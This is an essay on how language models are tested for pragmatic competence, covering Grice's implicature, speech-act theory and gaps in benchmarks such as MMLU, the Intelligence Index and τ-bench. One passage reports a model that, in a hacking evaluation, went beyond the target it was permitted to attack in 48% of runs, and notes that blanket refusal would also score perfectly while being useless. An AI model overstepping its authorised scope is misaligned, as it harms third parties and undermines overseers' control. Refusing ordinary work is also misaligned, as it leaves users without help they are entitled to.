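# Testing whether language models understand what people mean: the gap in standard benchmarks

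## What pragmatic competence is

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context. Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out from context what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and to respond accordingly. Psychologists and linguists have long tested it in people, including children, second-language learners and patients with brain injuries. More recently, researchers have begun to test it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people now talk to these systems much as they talk to each other, and leave a good deal unsaid.

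Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, illustrate pragmatic competence with the sentence "The elevator is out of order." A janitor who says it while pointing at the stairs is suggesting that the listener take them. A customer who says it to a store's facility manager is complaining and wants the elevator repaired. The literal meaning is the same both times, and a listener who understood only that would miss the suggestion or the complaint. This is a literal error, a reading that takes the words at face value when the speaker meant something else.

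Most of the terms for what the better listener does come from two sets of lectures at Harvard. In 1967, Paul Grice explained how a listener gets from the words to the unstated meaning. In 1955, J. L. Austin described the things people do by speaking, which John Searle later classified, starting from Austin's work.

### From the words to the implied meaning

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separates what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates. What a speaker says, in his sense, is close to the conventional meaning of the sentence, once the listener knows who "he" is and which sense of an ambiguous word applies. An implicature is a meaning the speaker conveys without stating it. In Grice's opening example, A asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark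 states only that the friend has not been to prison, but B implies something more by it, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to temptation.

How does A get there? Grice starts from the observation that conversation is normally a cooperative effort, in which people contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that moment. He calls this the Cooperative Principle. A listener who goes on assuming cooperation can treat an odd remark as a clue. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

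1. The speaker has said that *p*.
2. There is no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating.
3. He could not be cooperating unless he thought that *q*.
4. He knows that the listener can see this, and has done nothing to prevent the listener from thinking that *q*.
5. So he intends the listener to think that *q*, or is at least willing to allow it.

In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and gets the answer "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply does not mention milk, but any competent speaker of English takes it to mean that the milk has run out and the speaker plans to buy some, because it would otherwise be a strange thing to say.

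According to Grice, a listener works out what a speaker means from the conventional meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this and know that they do. Sometimes the inference depends mostly on background knowledge. In an example from the philosopher François Recanati's book *Literal Meaning*, a man asked whether he can cook answers "I am French." A listener will understand this as a yes only if they know that the French have a reputation for cooking well.

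Grice allows that listeners may grasp an implicature by intuition, without going through the steps, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. By that standard, a quick correct reading with no visible reasoning is as good as one worked out step by step.

"Be cooperative" is vague, so Grice breaks it down into four groups of expectations, called maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. The maxim of quality is not to say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, brief and orderly. A speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is likely to mislead, but when a speaker breaks one so blatantly that nobody could miss it, which Grice calls flouting, the listener looks for a reason.

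His examples of flouting are still the standard ones. For Quantity, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The teacher obviously knows more than that, so the reader infers that the pupil is no good at philosophy. For Quality, a man whose friend has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend," and everyone present understands the opposite. For Relation, a guest at a tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag, and after a silence another guest remarks on the delightful weather to signal that the first should drop the subject. For Manner, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of a song. The reviewer could have written "sang," so readers infer that something was badly wrong with the singing.

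A speaker can also imply something without breaking a maxim. When a motorist says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the answer is relevant provided that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, and this is the implicature. Saying too little can also imply different things in different cases. When A asks where C lives, B answers "Somewhere in the South of France," which is less than A needs for planning a trip, so A concludes that B does not know the town. The teacher's letter also said too little, but the teacher could not have been ignorant, so the explanation was reluctance.

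Some implicatures depend on the wording of a sentence rather than on the particular occasion. If a speaker says "X went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door", a hearer will assume that the house was not X's own. The speaker can cancel such an assumption by adding a few words, because the sentence does not state it. For the same reason, an implicature can be false while the sentence is true. A passer-by who tells a motorist where a garage is, knowing that it has closed for good, misleads the motorist without saying anything false.

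Grice admitted that "be relevant" conceals problems he found exceedingly difficult. He also noted that several explanations may each make sense of a remark, in which case what the speaker implicated is an open-ended list of alternatives. The remark about prison is an example. It is hard to write a test question with one right answer about such a remark.

### What people do by speaking

In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) pointed out that some sentences that look like statements perform actions instead of describing anything. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against it is naming the ship, and someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is betting. Such utterances can misfire, because the wrong person held the bottle or nobody took the bet, but they cannot be false. Austin used them to challenge philosophers' long-held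 assumption that the purpose of a statement is to describe some state of affairs, truly or falsely.

Austin later concluded that stating is also something people do, so the contrast between saying and doing fails. In its place he distinguished three acts within a single utterance. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as warning, ordering or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them. A man who says "You can't do that" has uttered a sentence, has protested, and may have stopped somebody. The distinction matters for pragmatic competence because a hearer can understand the locutionary act without knowing which illocutionary act the speaker is performing. Austin observes that a hearer may know exactly what "It is going to charge" means and still not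 know whether it is a statement or a warning.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle thought that Austin's list of illocutionary acts was really a list of English verbs, with no consistent principle behind it. He wrote an illocutionary act as F(p), where p is the content and F is the force with which the speaker presents it, and set out to classify the kinds of F. His main criteria are the point of the act, the mental state it expresses, and what he calls direction of fit.

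He explains direction of fit with a shopping list, an example he credits to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But if the man has bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his list with an eraser, and the husband cannot. The detective's words have to fit the world, as statements do; the husband has to make the world fit the words, as with orders and promises. The result is five classes:

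| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | State expressed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | Commit the speaker to something's being true | Words to world | Belief | "I state that it is raining" |
| Directives | Try to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Wish | "I order you to leave" |
| Commissives | Commit the speaker to a future action | World to words | Intention | "I promise to pay you the money" |
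| Expressives | Express a feeling about something taken as given | None | Varies (regret, gratitude) | "I apologize for stepping on your toe" |
| Declarations | Make something so by declaring it | Both | None | "I appoint you chairman" |

Speakers often perform one kind of speech act by performing another, which is called an indirect speech act. Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979) gives the example "I want you to do it," which states the speaker's wishes but, more importantly, makes a request. A summary of Searle's analysis from the publisher John Benjamins uses the usual terms: the request is the primary act, the one the speaker ultimately intends, and the statement is the secondary act, used to make the request. The analysis also explains why only some sentences lend themselves to this. "Can you reach the salt?" works as a request because it asks whether the hearer can reach the salt,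 and requesting the salt makes sense only if they can.

The janitor's remark about the elevator and the customer's both have the form of representatives but function as directives. They differ in the action each speaker wants.

Grice's and Searle's terms overlap considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* uses "Could you close the door?" to explain implicature, while *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of test datasets, lists "Can you open the window?" under speech acts. Two datasets can therefore put similar questions under different labels, so a model's "implicature" scores from different datasets may not be comparable.

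### Does it take a theory of mind?

Grice's five steps contain many claims about what somebody thinks, knows and intends. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The classic test of it is the Sally-Anne task. In the version in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. The question is where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Answering "on the table" requires distinguishing Sally's false belief from where the sandwich actually is.

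Some researchers think that understanding implied meaning depends heavily on this ability. They can point to models such as the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speaker and listener each reason about the other's mind. The listener judges a possible meaning *m*, after hearing an utterance *u*, by how likely a speaker with that meaning would have been to choose those words, weighted by how plausible the meaning was beforehand:

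P(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *m*) × P(*m*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hiring committee initially thinks the philosophy candidate is equally likely to be good or bad. Among letters from teachers, 1% of those for good philosophers mention only English and attendance, compared with 20% of those for bad ones. A committee that reads such a letter should be about 95% sure that the candidate is bad, because the teacher could have praised the candidate's philosophy but didn't.

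Others hold that the two abilities are distinct and that it is possible to have one without the other. Routine requests make this view plausible. A dinner guest who hears "Can you reach the salt?" passes it and hardly needs to reason about the host's beliefs. Conversely, answering the question about Sally involves no hidden meaning. Understanding irony probably requires more reasoning about beliefs, since it depends on everyone present knowing that the speaker does not believe what they are saying. Whether theory of mind is needed may well differ, then, between kinds of implied meaning. Hu and colleagues suggest that language models could help settle the dispute, because a model that handled implied meaning but failed at theory of mind would be evidence against the idea that the first strictly requires the second.

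Language skill and reasoning about minds are hard to test separately because a test for a language model has to present its situation in words, as van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models*. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." Suppose the writer adds that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents. Someone watching the scene would learn almost nothing from that, but a reader who expects writers to mention things for a reason may conclude that Sam can rely only on the label. This is ordinary Gricean reasoning, and it leads to the wrong answer on a theory-of-mind test.

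Hu and colleagues also distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing them the same way. A lookup table, for example, can return correct products without multiplying. Similarly, a good score on a test of implied meaning is evidence about a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about how the model arrives at them.

### What a character means and what a user wants

Many tests of pragmatic competence ask the model to read a story in which two people talk and say what one of them meant. When a user types a request to an assistant, the model is the one being addressed and has to act on the request. The literature often doesn't distinguish between these two abilities. Koo and colleagues, for instance, justify their test by arguing that personal agents must understand their users' intentions, though its questions are about remarks that fictional characters make to one another.

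The abilities overlap, since an assistant that misses a complaint will not deal with it. But understanding what someone means does not settle how to respond. If a tenant types "The elevator is out of order" to a building's AI assistant, the assistant may correctly conclude that the tenant wants it fixed. It still has to decide whether to order a repair at once, check whether somebody has already reported the fault, or ask which elevator the tenant means.

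User intent, meaning what the person addressing the model wants from it, also includes things the person hasn't implicated. By Grice's definition, a speaker implicates something only if he thinks the listener can work it out. Suppose a user who hates leaving before eight in the morning asks for a flight to Chicago and forgets to mention this preference. The user has implicated nothing about departure times, but the preference is still part of what the user wants, and a good assistant would find it in earlier bookings or ask.

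An assistant has to judge when to ask and when to act, which the reader of a story does not. A wrong guess about a font wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while a wrong guess about which files to delete may destroy a week's work. But questions take up the user's time too, and an assistant that checks every detail hands the job back to the user. As a rough rule, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the damage it would do, outweighs the nuisance of the question. Timing also matters. Grice compared conversation to practical help, and noted that someone mixing the ingredients for a cake does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, though it might be useful later.

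### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare models. In pragmatics, an item usually consists of a short context, an utterance and a question about what the speaker meant. Researchers write some items themselves (constructed items) and take others from existing conversation, such as a television script (dialogue-derived items). The answer key records the interpretation that the benchmark's creators consider correct.

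The multiple-choice format is common because a computer can mark it. An item about the janitor might offer three readings: he is suggesting the stairs, he is only reporting a fault, or he wants the listener to repair the elevator. The second catches models that take him literally, and the third catches models that look for a hidden meaning but find the wrong one. Koo and colleagues describe an earlier test, for students with mild intellectual disability, with answer options designed the same way.

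Scores on such items mean little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. One simple correction subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the result by the difference between a perfect score and the chance level. A score of 60% is then 20% of the possible improvement over guessing with two options and about 47% with four.

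The other point of comparison is the human baseline, the score of a sample of people on the same items. It should be measured because people make mistakes too. With the popcorn story, researchers assumed that making the bag transparent would not trouble human readers. But people's scores also dropped when another team tested them on such changes, though the models still did significantly worse.

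## What the standard benchmarks test, and what their questions leave out

Two papers by overlapping teams at Seoul National University argue that the usual benchmarks neglect pragmatic competence. In *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) criticized "a predominant focus" on reasoning, computation and knowledge, and an emphasis on literal meaning. A year later, Koo and colleagues made the stronger claim that current benchmarking "solely focuses on" knowledge processing, logical reasoning and computation. They think this matters more as the public starts to use language models as personal agents.

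Both papers support the claim by citing the same two benchmarks, ARC (2018) and MMLU (2020), which is weak evidence for "solely." Koo and colleagues also describe several earlier tests of models' pragmatic abilities, so they can't have meant that nobody runs such tests. A more sensible reading is that the most prominent scores, those that developers advertise and leaderboards rank, have little to do with implied meaning. Anyone can check this against the benchmark results that developers publish.

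### The older benchmarks

Five benchmarks dominated the early comparisons of large language models:

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A four-option question from one of 57 subjects, such as law or virology | The letter of the right option |
| ARC | A multiple-choice science question at school level | The letter of the right option |
| GSM8K | An arithmetic word problem that takes a few steps | The right final number |
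| MATH | A problem from a high-school mathematics competition | The right final answer |
| HumanEval | The first lines of a Python function and a description of what it should do | Code that passes a set of automatic tests |

(ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. The ARC-AGI puzzles that appear in current announcements are a different test.)

The Seoul group's description fits all five benchmarks, but it is partly out of date because all five are now saturated. The best models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences mean little. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) already reported scores close to 90% on MMLU for most modern models. It also reported errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions, and in 57% of those on virology, so faulty questions probably explain some of the lost marks.

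### Why the model learns nothing about the asker

Consider an invented item in the style of GSM8K:

> A bakery sells muffins for $3 each. Priya has $70 and wants to buy one muffin for each of the 24 people in her office. How many more dollars does she need?

The muffins cost $72, so the answer is 2. Now suppose Priya herself types to an assistant: "24 people in the office Friday, muffins downstairs are $3 each and I've got 70 from petty cash."

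The arithmetic hasn't changed, but her message contains no question. She probably wants to know whether the money is enough, and she may also want a way round the problem if it isn't. She doesn't say whether everyone gets exactly one muffin, whether she is one of the 24, or whether she could add two dollars of her own. Whoever wrote the test item decided all of this in advance. A reply of "2" gets full marks on the item but would confuse Priya. A helpful reply would tell her that she is $2 short and perhaps suggest asking the bakery for a discount on two dozen.

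The multiple-choice format also removes the need to work out why someone is asking. A model can choose an option in a question about drug doses without considering whether the person asking is a student revising for an exam or a nurse about to give an injection, although a good assistant might answer them quite differently.

Benchmark creators also want each question to have one defensible answer, so when experts disagree about a question, it is natural to fix it or drop it. Miller and Tang, for example, prefer SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, partly because expert annotators agreed on 94.4% of its answers, compared with 74% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement is a good standard for a test of facts, but it would also exclude many requests whose meaning depends on who is asking, since two careful readers can easily disagree about what Priya wants.

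These items do involve some implied meaning. "Priya has $70" is strictly true if she has $100, but everybody who solves the problem takes it to mean exactly $70. Without this implicature the problem has no solution, so the Seoul group's phrase about literal meaning is a little too strong. Still, such inferences hardly vary from one word problem to the next, and a solver can make them without knowing anything about the person who asked.

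Scores on such items may still be informative about pragmatic competence, since the models that do well on arithmetic might also be the ones that understand what Priya means. Whether they are depends on how scores correlate across benchmarks, not on what the items contain.

### What developers reported in late 2026

Miller and Tang (2025) went through the release notes and technical specifications of recent models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and listed 19 text benchmarks in common use. Two, Chatbot Arena and WebDev Arena, rank models by human votes. The other 17 test skills such as mathematics, programming, factual recall and finding information in long documents.

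The list has changed quickly since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it launched in September 2026, reports 40 rows of results. Only three of the 19 benchmarks reappear in some version: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and MRCR (a test of retrieval from long texts). Eleven of the rows cover coding and cybersecurity, ten cover professional tasks and operating a computer, eight cover academic subjects, science and medicine, and five cover abstract puzzles and long contexts. The other six are listed under alignment.

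No row in the table measures how well a model works out what a user meant but did not say. Yet in its announcement, OpenAI claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent." It describes the right behavior well, saying that Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and it gives examples from everyday tasks. The measurement it offers with this claim tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

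That result is important, and it concerns user intent in one sense, since the user presumably did not want an attack on somebody else's system. But a model can stay within limits without finding out what someone wants. A model that refused to do anything would also have scored 0%, and it would have been useless to Priya.

Google and Anthropic promoted their November releases similarly. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google reported first place on AutomationBench, which tests work across business software, and on benchmarks of legal research and tax work. It also reported second place for "steerability" on the Agent Arena Index, which, judging by the name, has more to do with how an agent responds to its user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) emphasizes coding, reasoning and vision.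 In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the first batch of testimonials praises how the model understands what you intend. That praise may well be accurate, but companies choose which testimonials to publish.

### What goes into a composite index

Each developer chooses its own tests, so buyers often look at composite indices, which combine several benchmarks into one number. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a prominent one, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at the top in November, with Gemini 4 Neon third. Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations. Sorted by what earns the mark, they look like this:

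| What earns the mark | Evaluations | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | AA-Omniscience (facts, with credit for not making things up), HLE-Diamond (academic questions), CritPt (physics) | 35% |
| Passing automatic checks on the finished work | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, AutomationBench-AA | 30% |
| Meeting a written list of criteria, sometimes along with other checks | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software), GDP.pdf (questions about long documents), AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 35% |

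"Knowledge, reasoning and computation" no longer describes the whole index. More than half of it consists of extended work, such as repairing software or preparing a report from a company's files, and only about a third resembles an exam. A critic repeating the Seoul group's claim today would need to qualify it.

The new tasks are longer and harder than the old questions, but their designers still try to specify them fully. AA-Briefcase, for example, comes closer than most to ordinary work. Its 91 tasks are spread over four simulated projects that each last several weeks, and the model has to find what it needs among thousands of files, including emails, interview transcripts and exports from the messaging program Slack. Reading those files probably takes some pragmatic competence, since colleagues leave plenty unsaid when they write to each other. But the instructions give the exact name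 of every file the model must submit. The model is also told that it cannot interact with the user and should record any assumptions in its closing summary. If it is unsure what the client wants, it has to guess, whereas a consultant would send an email. Other language models then grade the result, so nobody who wanted the report judges whether it is what they had in mind.

AutomationBench-AA comes closer to testing whether a model respects unstated wishes. It checks that the model meets the task's objectives and doesn't break any guardrails, which are conditions that already hold when the task starts. A model that breaks a single guardrail scores zero on the task. People who ask for a change to a customer's record rarely add that the other records should stay the same, so when the instructions don't mention a guardrail, the benchmark rewards a model for respecting an unstated expectation.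 But these are mostly expectations that any user would have.

Developers can also run a test in a way that removes what little there is to infer. When OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode, it gave the model a message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files and to follow the conventions of the existing code. An experienced programmer joining a project would be expected to know these things. OpenAI says the message resembles one its coding product Codex already uses, and that it did not optimize the wording for the test. Still, with the message included, the score reflects how well the model follows these expectations once they are stated, much more than how well it would have guessed them.

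### What people use assistants for

Miller and Tang compared benchmarks with recorded use. They started from a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, took the tasks on which ChatGPT promised large time savings, and sorted them into six capabilities. They then checked these against data from Anthropic that matched over four million prompts to its assistant Claude with entries in a catalog of occupational tasks. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of all prompts, and Miller and Tang assigned each of them to one or more capabilities by hand:

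| Capability | Share of use, top 100 tasks | Widely used benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Yes |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None found |
| Generation (drafting, ideas) | 25.5% | Weak coverage |
| Information retrieval | 16.6% | Yes |
| Summarization | 16.6% | Weak coverage |
| Data structuring (such as reformatting references) | 4.0% | None found |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can involve several capabilities. Reviewing work is part of well over half of this use, but Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for it.

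This supports the Seoul group less than it might seem to. The two researchers sorted the tasks themselves and made up the example prompts they used to justify their choices, so other people might have sorted the tasks differently. More importantly, their categories describe the kind of task, not how much the user leaves unsaid. A benchmark for reviewing emails could state the recipient, purpose and desired tone in every item, and it would fill the gap in the table without testing pragmatic competence. Still, their example of a reviewing request, to check an email "for tone and clarity," shows why the omission matters. The right tone depends on who will read the email and on what has already happened between the sender and the reader, and users often won't think to mention either.

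Data on ChatGPT show a different pattern of use. OpenAI's economists sort messages by what the user wants. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "asking" as seeking information or clarification, "doing" as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task, and "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without seeking either. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that 49% of messages are "asking", 40% "doing" and 11% "expressing". At work, the share of "doing" rises to 56%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that "asking" was the most common category in every country.

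Practical guidance was the most common topic, at 28.3% of requests according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Programming made up only about 4.2% of the chats, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, and the most common writing task was editing or critiquing text, which is roughly what Miller and Tang call reviewing work. These figures come from OpenAI's 2025 study, but the order at the top seems stable, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses.

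The mix of uses varies considerably with the sample. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which relies on a public collection of chat logs called WildChat, reports a lower share for practical guidance (14.7%) and a higher share for self-expression (16.7%, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's global figures). Technical requests are the most common kind in the Claude data but rare in ChatGPT's. This is partly because the two studies count different things and partly because OpenAI's dataset excludes business accounts and Codex, which OpenAI acknowledges probably makes technical use look rarer than it is.

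Even allowing for that, the Intelligence Index is a poor match for what people ask of ChatGPT. Half of the index is coding and science, while the most common thing people want from ChatGPT is practical advice. Artificial Analysis offers the index as a guide for developers, and the weighting is defensible for that purpose, since one failed software migration may matter more to a developer than a thousand mediocre recipes. But the index gives ordinary users no reason to expect that the top-ranked model will be the best at understanding them.

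The usage figures don't record how often a message leaves out something the assistant needs. Sorting messages into asking, doing and expressing also takes pragmatic competence. In Searle's terms, asking and doing are both directives. "My landlord still hasn't fixed the elevator" could be an expression of annoyance or an indirect request for advice about tenants' rights, and an automatic classifier has to pick one. If it takes statements literally, it will count some requests as "expressing," and the published shares will include that error.

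### Partial exceptions

Some prominent evaluations do involve what a user wants, which is why "solely" is too strong.

Human preference voting brings in real users. On Chatbot Arena, a person types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A program turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which the expected chance that model A beats model B is

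P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. WebDev Arena applies the same idea to building web pages, with requests as vague as "Build a chess game." In May 2025, according to Miller and Tang, Google's best model had a rating of 1420 there and Anthropic's had 1357. The formula translates this lead of 63 points into winning about 59% of direct comparisons.

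The voter made the request and knows what they meant, whether or not they said it, which gives voting a great advantage over any answer key. But the rating doesn't separate understanding from other qualities. Google's model may have won its 59% because it better understood what people wanted, or because its pages looked nicer or contained fewer bugs. Voters can also miss problems. Someone who forgot to mention that the game should work on a phone may not notice until after voting that it doesn't.

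Instruction-following tests make the user's wishes explicit. IFBench, which Artificial Analysis runs on 294 questions, adds precise requirements to a request, and a program checks whether the reply meets them. A typical requirement for this kind of test would be a limit on the number of sentences. This covers an important part of user intent, because an assistant that ignores explicit instructions is unlikely to do better at inferring unstated wishes. But the program can only check whether a reply follows the literal wording. Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence explanation because they are in a hurry. A 150-word sentence strung together with semicolons would pass the check, even though it takes the instruction too literally and is too long for the user to read quickly. IFBench scores can therefore rise without any improvement in pragmatic competence.

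Customer-service simulations come closest to a real conversation. In τ-bench, from the company Sierra, one language model plays a customer with a script, while the model being tested plays the service agent, with access to a database and a set of company rules. The customer reveals the details over several turns, and the score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. For example, a script might have the customer want to exchange a jacket for a larger size, or get a refund if there isn't one. The customer might begin with "The jacket I ordered is no good." The agent would fail if it immediately refunded the money or if it only apologized.

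τ-bench penalizes acting on a wrong guess about what the customer wants, which none of the older benchmarks does. But it requires little inference, because the agent can ask what is wrong with the jacket and what the customer would like to happen, and the simulated customer will answer from the script. Real customers lose patience with these questions, or have no settled preference until somebody describes the options. An agent that worked out the likely problem from the order history would get the same mark as one that asked six questions. π-Bench, a test of personal assistants, does give credit for resolving needs before the user has to state them.

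The Intelligence Index, which ranks the leading models, for a while included a descendant of τ-bench. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a telecom version with a harder one set in banking, and its August update (Artificial Analysis, 2026) kept the banking test. That test is not among the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, so the index no longer includes a simulated conversation with a customer. IFBench is now one of the extra tests that Artificial Analysis reports separately.

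## Whether knowledge and reasoning scores predict pragmatic ones

If scores on law or arithmetic questions predict pragmatic competence, the gap in the standard benchmarks does little harm, because a buyer can infer how models rank on pragmatics from how they rank on knowledge.

### Fifty-three pairs out of 55

The best evidence for this comes from the Seoul group, and it complicates the group's complaint about standard benchmarks. *MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the group's earlier Korean test to English, German and Chinese, with 240 questions about implied meaning and 60 about literal meaning in each language. The researchers tested 15 models and compared the English results for 11 of them with published scores on better-known benchmarks.

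They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, a correlation that ignores how far apart the scores are and looks only at their order. Take any two models. If the same model is ahead on both tests, the pair is concordant, and if each test puts a different model ahead, the pair is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0.

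The eleven models form 55 pairs, and MultiPragEval and MMLU rank 53 of them in the same order. One pair is reversed, with Qwen-7B scoring higher than Gemma-7B on implied meaning (50.3 to 35.0) but lower on MMLU (61.7 to 66.0). Llama 3 8B and Qwen-14B tie on implied meaning at 53.3, so that pair counts neither way. Kendall's tau is therefore (53 − 1) / 55 = 0.945. A common variant adjusts for the tie by dividing by √(54 × 55) instead, which gives 0.954. Both round to the 0.95 that Park and colleagues report.

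| Benchmark | Kendall's tau with MultiPragEval (English) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.95 |
| MATH | 0.92 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.84 |
| ARC | 0.81 |
| HumanEval | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.73 |

With so few models, small differences in this table mean little. Chatbot Arena has four discordant pairs and MMLU has one, which is hardly enough to conclude that exam questions predict pragmatic competence better than human votes do. The tau for GSM8K may also be too low. Park and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 77.4% for Llama 2 13B, although the model gets 6.7% on MATH and the 7B version gets only 25.7% on GSM8K. Four of the seven discordant pairs depend on that score. If the true score lay between those of Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, tau would be about 0.88.

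Park and colleagues were surprised that scores in competition mathematics correlate with scores in understanding hints, and suggest that both may draw on logical reasoning. This is plausible, since Grice's five steps from the words to the implied meaning are a chain of reasoning. Test format can't explain much of the correlation. MultiPragEval and MMLU are both multiple-choice, so a model that handles the format badly loses marks on both, but MATH requires the model to produce its own answer and correlates with MultiPragEval almost as well as MMLU does.

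### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use factor analysis to find out how much of this a single underlying dimension could account for. In the simplest version, with all scores standardized,

score of model *j* on benchmark *i* = λᵢ × gⱼ + error

Here gⱼ is the model's position on the general factor, and λᵢ is the benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with that factor. The squared loading is the share of the variance in scores that the factor accounts for. If nothing else connects two benchmarks, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

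Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied the method to Artificial Analysis data on 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor was enough, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. GPQA's difficult science questions had the highest loading, 0.94. IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, loaded at 0.86, and τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, at 0.82. The factor thus accounts for about 74% of the differences between models on IFBench and 67% on τ-bench.

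IFBench and τ-bench come closer to testing user intent than the other eight benchmarks, so their loadings give some support to the idea of a proxy. That support is limited because IFBench spells out its requirements and an agent in τ-bench can ask the user. The analysis shows that models that do well at science also tend to do well at carrying out stated wishes. It doesn't show whether they can guess unstated ones, because none of the ten benchmarks tests implied meaning.

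The loading of an instruction test also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analyzed 1,543 models from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and again found one general factor. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a loading of 0.95, so the factor explained 91% of the differences in its scores. IFEval, an older test of the same type as IFBench, had a loading of only 0.59, so the factor explained about 35%. IFEval's loading was probably low because the leaderboard contains many models made by further training the same few base models. Two such variants know nearly the same facts, but one may follow instructions much better than the other.

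Snarks is the nearest thing to a pragmatics test in this type of analysis. The model sees two nearly identical sentences and must pick the sarcastic one. Kearns (2025) included Snarks among 19 tasks, mostly puzzles about things like logic, dates and objects, in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns held out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models on the held-out task to learn how those abilities relate to scores on it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

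Scores on Snarks, a test of sarcasm detection, were fairly easy to predict from other scores. The mean squared error was 0.53, compared with 1.16 for the average task and 3.26 when Snarks scores were predicted from model size alone. This supports using other scores as a proxy for at least one kind of implied meaning. But Kearns worked with log-odds rather than percentages, and an error of 0.53 means that a typical prediction was off by about 0.7 on that scale, which can be as much as 17 percentage points near the middle of the range. Estimates this rough can separate a weak model from a strong one, but they can't show which of two similar models is better at detecting sarcasm.

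### Why almost everything correlates

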